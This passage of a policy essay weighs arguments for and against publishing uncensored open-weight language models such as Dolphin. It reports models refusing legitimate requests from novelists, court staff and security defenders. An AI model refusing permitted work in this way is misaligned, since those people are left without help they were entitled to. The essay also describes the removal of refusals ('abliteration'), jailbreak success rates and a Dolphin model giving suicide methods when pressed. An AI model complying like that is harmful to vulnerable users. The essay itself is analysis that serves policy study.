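The second argument is that models refuse some legitimate requests, and people who make those requests should have a model that answers them. Hartford mentions novelists whose characters commit murder, as in *Game of Thrones*. Models also refused requests from Swiss Federal Supreme Court staff working on criminal cases and from Hugging Face's defenders during the July 2026 break-in.

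Better-judged refusals might help these people without helping criminals. In the Swiss tests, one ordinary chat model refused nothing, whereas abliterating Llama also made it answer harmful requests far more often.

However, a model's judgement is limited because its only input is text. A security tester and a criminal can type the same sentence, so any rule will turn away some honest people or help some dishonest ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies monitoring closed models (those whose weights they keep private) have this problem too, since searching software for flaws isn't misuse in itself.

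Whether wrongly refusing or wrongly answering is worse depends on the request. A villain's speech does little harm, whoever asks for it. Hartford's example of someone who is curious about how to build a bomb is much less persuasive, because the answer would be just as useful to a bomber.

### "It's my computer"

Hartford's third argument is that he owns the model on his computer, so it should do what he wants, like his toaster, car and knife, and not argue with him. He adds that people are responsible for what they do with a model's output, just as they are with a knife.

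This is a good argument for letting people modify their own copy, but publishing a modified model gives it to thousands of strangers, a few of whom will probably misuse it. 404 Media compared this to blueprints for 3D-printed guns, which anyone can download. Holding users responsible also requires finding them, and a developer can't trace misuse of downloaded weights back to a person.

The best reply is that few owners know how to modify a model, so the freedom to do so helps them little unless somebody publishes modified models. Text also differs from a gun in that somebody still has to act on it, though this difference matters less the more the text helps that person.

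### Do users add their own safeguards?

The fourth argument is that people should be able to give a model the values they choose, which Hartford calls composable alignment. To do that, he says, they must start with a model that follows instructions but has no alignment of its own, so somebody has to publish one. He told 404 Media that he doesn't oppose alignment but thinks whoever runs the service should be responsible for it. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then each have an AI that suits them.

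Developers can start with a model that has built-in refusals and train them out, as Perplexity did with the political refusals in DeepSeek's model. Some of those refusals returned in the quantized copy, though, which supports Hartford's argument. Building on someone else's choices can be unreliable, and starting with a model without them avoids the problem.

The argument also assumes that people will add their own safeguards, as Dolphin's makers advise, but there seem to be no figures on how many do. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. Venice.ai made an uncensored Dolphin model the default for all its users, and developers who picked Dolphin only because Ollama listed it may not have noticed that it lacks built-in refusals. Muah.AI did have rules, but some users got around them.

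People who run a model only for themselves have little reason to add a filter. A service can add a basic safeguard with little work. A brief instruction to refuse harmful requests made Mixtral Instruct answer far fewer of them. Nobody has published the same test on Dolphin or checked how many services that run it use such an instruction.

### The Andreessen Horowitz grant

In 2023, 404 Media criticised the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding Hartford's work. The firm had announced grants that would let open-source developers continue "without the pressure to generate financial returns", but didn't say how much it was giving. Hartford said its only condition was that it could decide whether he thanked it when he released the model. The firm also planned a dinner for the recipients, hoping it would lead to some start-up ideas.

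The reporter ran two of Hartford's Llama-based models locally. When asked about suicide, the Llama 2 version of Dolphin gave a warning and a helpline number, but it described methods when the reporter insisted. ChatGPT declined. When asked for a plan to round up Jews in the United States, Dolphin first explained what was wrong with the question, but when pressed it suggested which government agencies would have to cooperate. Dolphin called claims about race and intelligence myths, while Hartford's uncensored WizardLM said there was "some evidence" for them.

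The reporter asked only a handful of questions and didn't compare the answers with what a search engine returns. Dolphin's first replies were also fairly responsible. But the suicide test exposes a gap in Hartford's position that safeguards are the service provider's job. Someone in a crisis who is using a downloaded model has no service provider, so the only safeguard is whatever caution the model's maker left in. The comparison with a knife doesn't help here, because the person at risk is the user.

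The article also quotes Abeba Birhane, who studies racist and sexist bias in training data. She favours openness because outsiders can at least examine open data and the models trained on it, which they can't do with OpenAI's. Her argument applies whether or not an open model refuses requests, so it supports publishing weights in general more than it supports removing refusals.

### What a modified model adds

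Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk to society that open-weight models create compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose six steps for estimating it and find that six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed left some steps incomplete.

The table applies the steps to two harms. The analysis of software flaws dates from early 2024 and comes from the same source as the steps. The scam column uses the same steps for a harm that takes little skill.

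| Step | Writing a scam email | Finding an unknown flaw in software |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do it | almost anyone | hackers, small groups and states |
| Risk without open models | already common | attackers have long had automated tools |
| Existing defences | email filters, which work on human and AI text | several layers of protection, and rewards for reporting flaws |
| What open models add | better wording, and more emails | no known case of success in early 2024 |
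| Possible new defences | better filters | defenders can search their own code with the same models |
| Main uncertainty | how many more people the emails fool | whether defenders keep their advantage |

Removing refusals probably adds little to the risk of scam emails, because a fraudster can ask an ordinary chatbot for a polite letter from a bank without mentioning fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-assisted scams as well documented, but says there is little systematic data on how common they are. For software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low at the time.

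Marginal risk depends on how much skill a model replaces, so it can be high even for a harm that takes little skill with the model. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Once someone has fine-tuned an image model on a particular person, people with no expertise can make such pictures far more easily than with Photoshop, and the existing defences are weak.

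The answer also depends on what else a wrongdoer could use. Someone with technical skill gains little from Dolphin Mixtral, because the Mixtral base model contains much the same information and Mixtral Instruct often complies anyway. Llama 2-Chat refused far more, but a skilled person could remove its refusals cheaply.

Ordinary users can't strip a model's safeguards themselves, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that they don't need to, because one capable team can do it and publish the result for everyone. A hobbyist's upload therefore helps unskilled people most, though they are also the least able to carry out a difficult attack unless the model can do the difficult parts for them.

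A wrongdoer could also try to jailbreak a commercial service. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, that is about 7% per attempt:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

This is only a rough guide. The 2026 edition uses the same ten-attempt measure for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, so the figure may come from those tests. Uncensored models answer most harmful requests at the first attempt, with no company monitoring their use, but commercial models are usually more capable.

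### From Mixtral to GLM-5.3

Mixtral 8x7B came out nine months after GPT-4 and roughly matched GPT-3.5 on Mistral's own tests. With or without refusals, it would have been little use to someone who wanted expert help with a cyberattack. Today, Dolphin Mixtral adds almost nothing to what a wrongdoer can get, because far stronger open models are free to download.

Those stronger models are the harder case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, its *Open-weight models* page reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open model.

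*How far behind are open models* (2026) argues that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though it adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if outside companies run the open models badly. If open developers keep publishing whatever they build, withholding a dangerous capability from the public would only delay its spread, even with a gap of a year.

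In September 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes the report in a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Anthropic makes the closed Claude models and competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so an independent assessment would be more convincing. Epoch AI's ranking supports the claim that GLM-5.3 is capable, but doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack.

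Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement about software flaws is out of date. They assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, which is now disputed. On biology, they cited two studies in which language models gave people little more access to dangerous information than the internet did. But in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

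Refusals also matter more as models improve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research showing that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. The hardware needed to run the largest models should be too expensive for most people, but Abliteration.ai already rents out a modified GLM-5.3 that customers can use through a web browser without that hardware.

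The small increases in risk that OpenAI's researchers warned about also compound. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, it ends up 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

### Advocates and critics in 2026

The argument over open weights became public in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Andreessen Horowitz signed NVIDIA's letter supporting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies among the signatories and quotes the letter's claim that closed models are not inherently safe, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

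There is evidence of misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a September revelation that someone had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. But Anthropic can at least screen requests and close accounts, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in MIT Technology Review, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power. This is a broader version of Hartford's first argument, and it applies whether or not a model refuses requests.

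Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a statement Anthropic published that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed (The Next Web's *Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight AI models*, 2026).

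On Amodei's view, few people would have reason to object to Dolphin Mixtral. The dispute is about which newer models count as dangerous and who decides that.

### Middle positions

Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* rejects the choice between open and closed, and several proposals fall between the two. Concordia AI and Z.ai put most of the decision on the original developer. They recommend full release only if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and the uncensored versions that others will make. If the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, they recommend a restricted or staged release, and if it is unacceptable, they recommend holding the model back.

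They would also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model well below that level would need only simplified checks, while one that exceeded it would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit. Under this rule, a new model as weak as Mixtral would pass easily.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then access widened, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the model. It doesn't stop people from modifying the weights after publication, and by early October Hugging Face was already removing an abliterated version.

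Developers could instead give the weights, or a version with fewer refusals, only to people they have vetted. This would suit a court or a security company, which can prove who it is and what it needs. It would suit a novelist less well, and users would lose some of the privacy they want from a model at home. Vetted users can also leak the weights. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers in February 2023, and by March other people were sharing it online.

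Hosting sites could check who downloads certain models, or remove the most dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find copies elsewhere. Removal is still useful because casual users gain most from a ready-made uncensored model. Removing old, weak models would be excessive, since it would inconvenience writers and hobbyists and prevent very little harm.

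Makers of uncensored models could also publish them with a separate guard model that screens requests and answers and is switched on by default. Anyone could turn it off, so it wouldn't stop a criminal, and owners would keep the control that Hartford wants for them. But it could help someone like the suicidal user in 404 Media's test, who might never change the settings.
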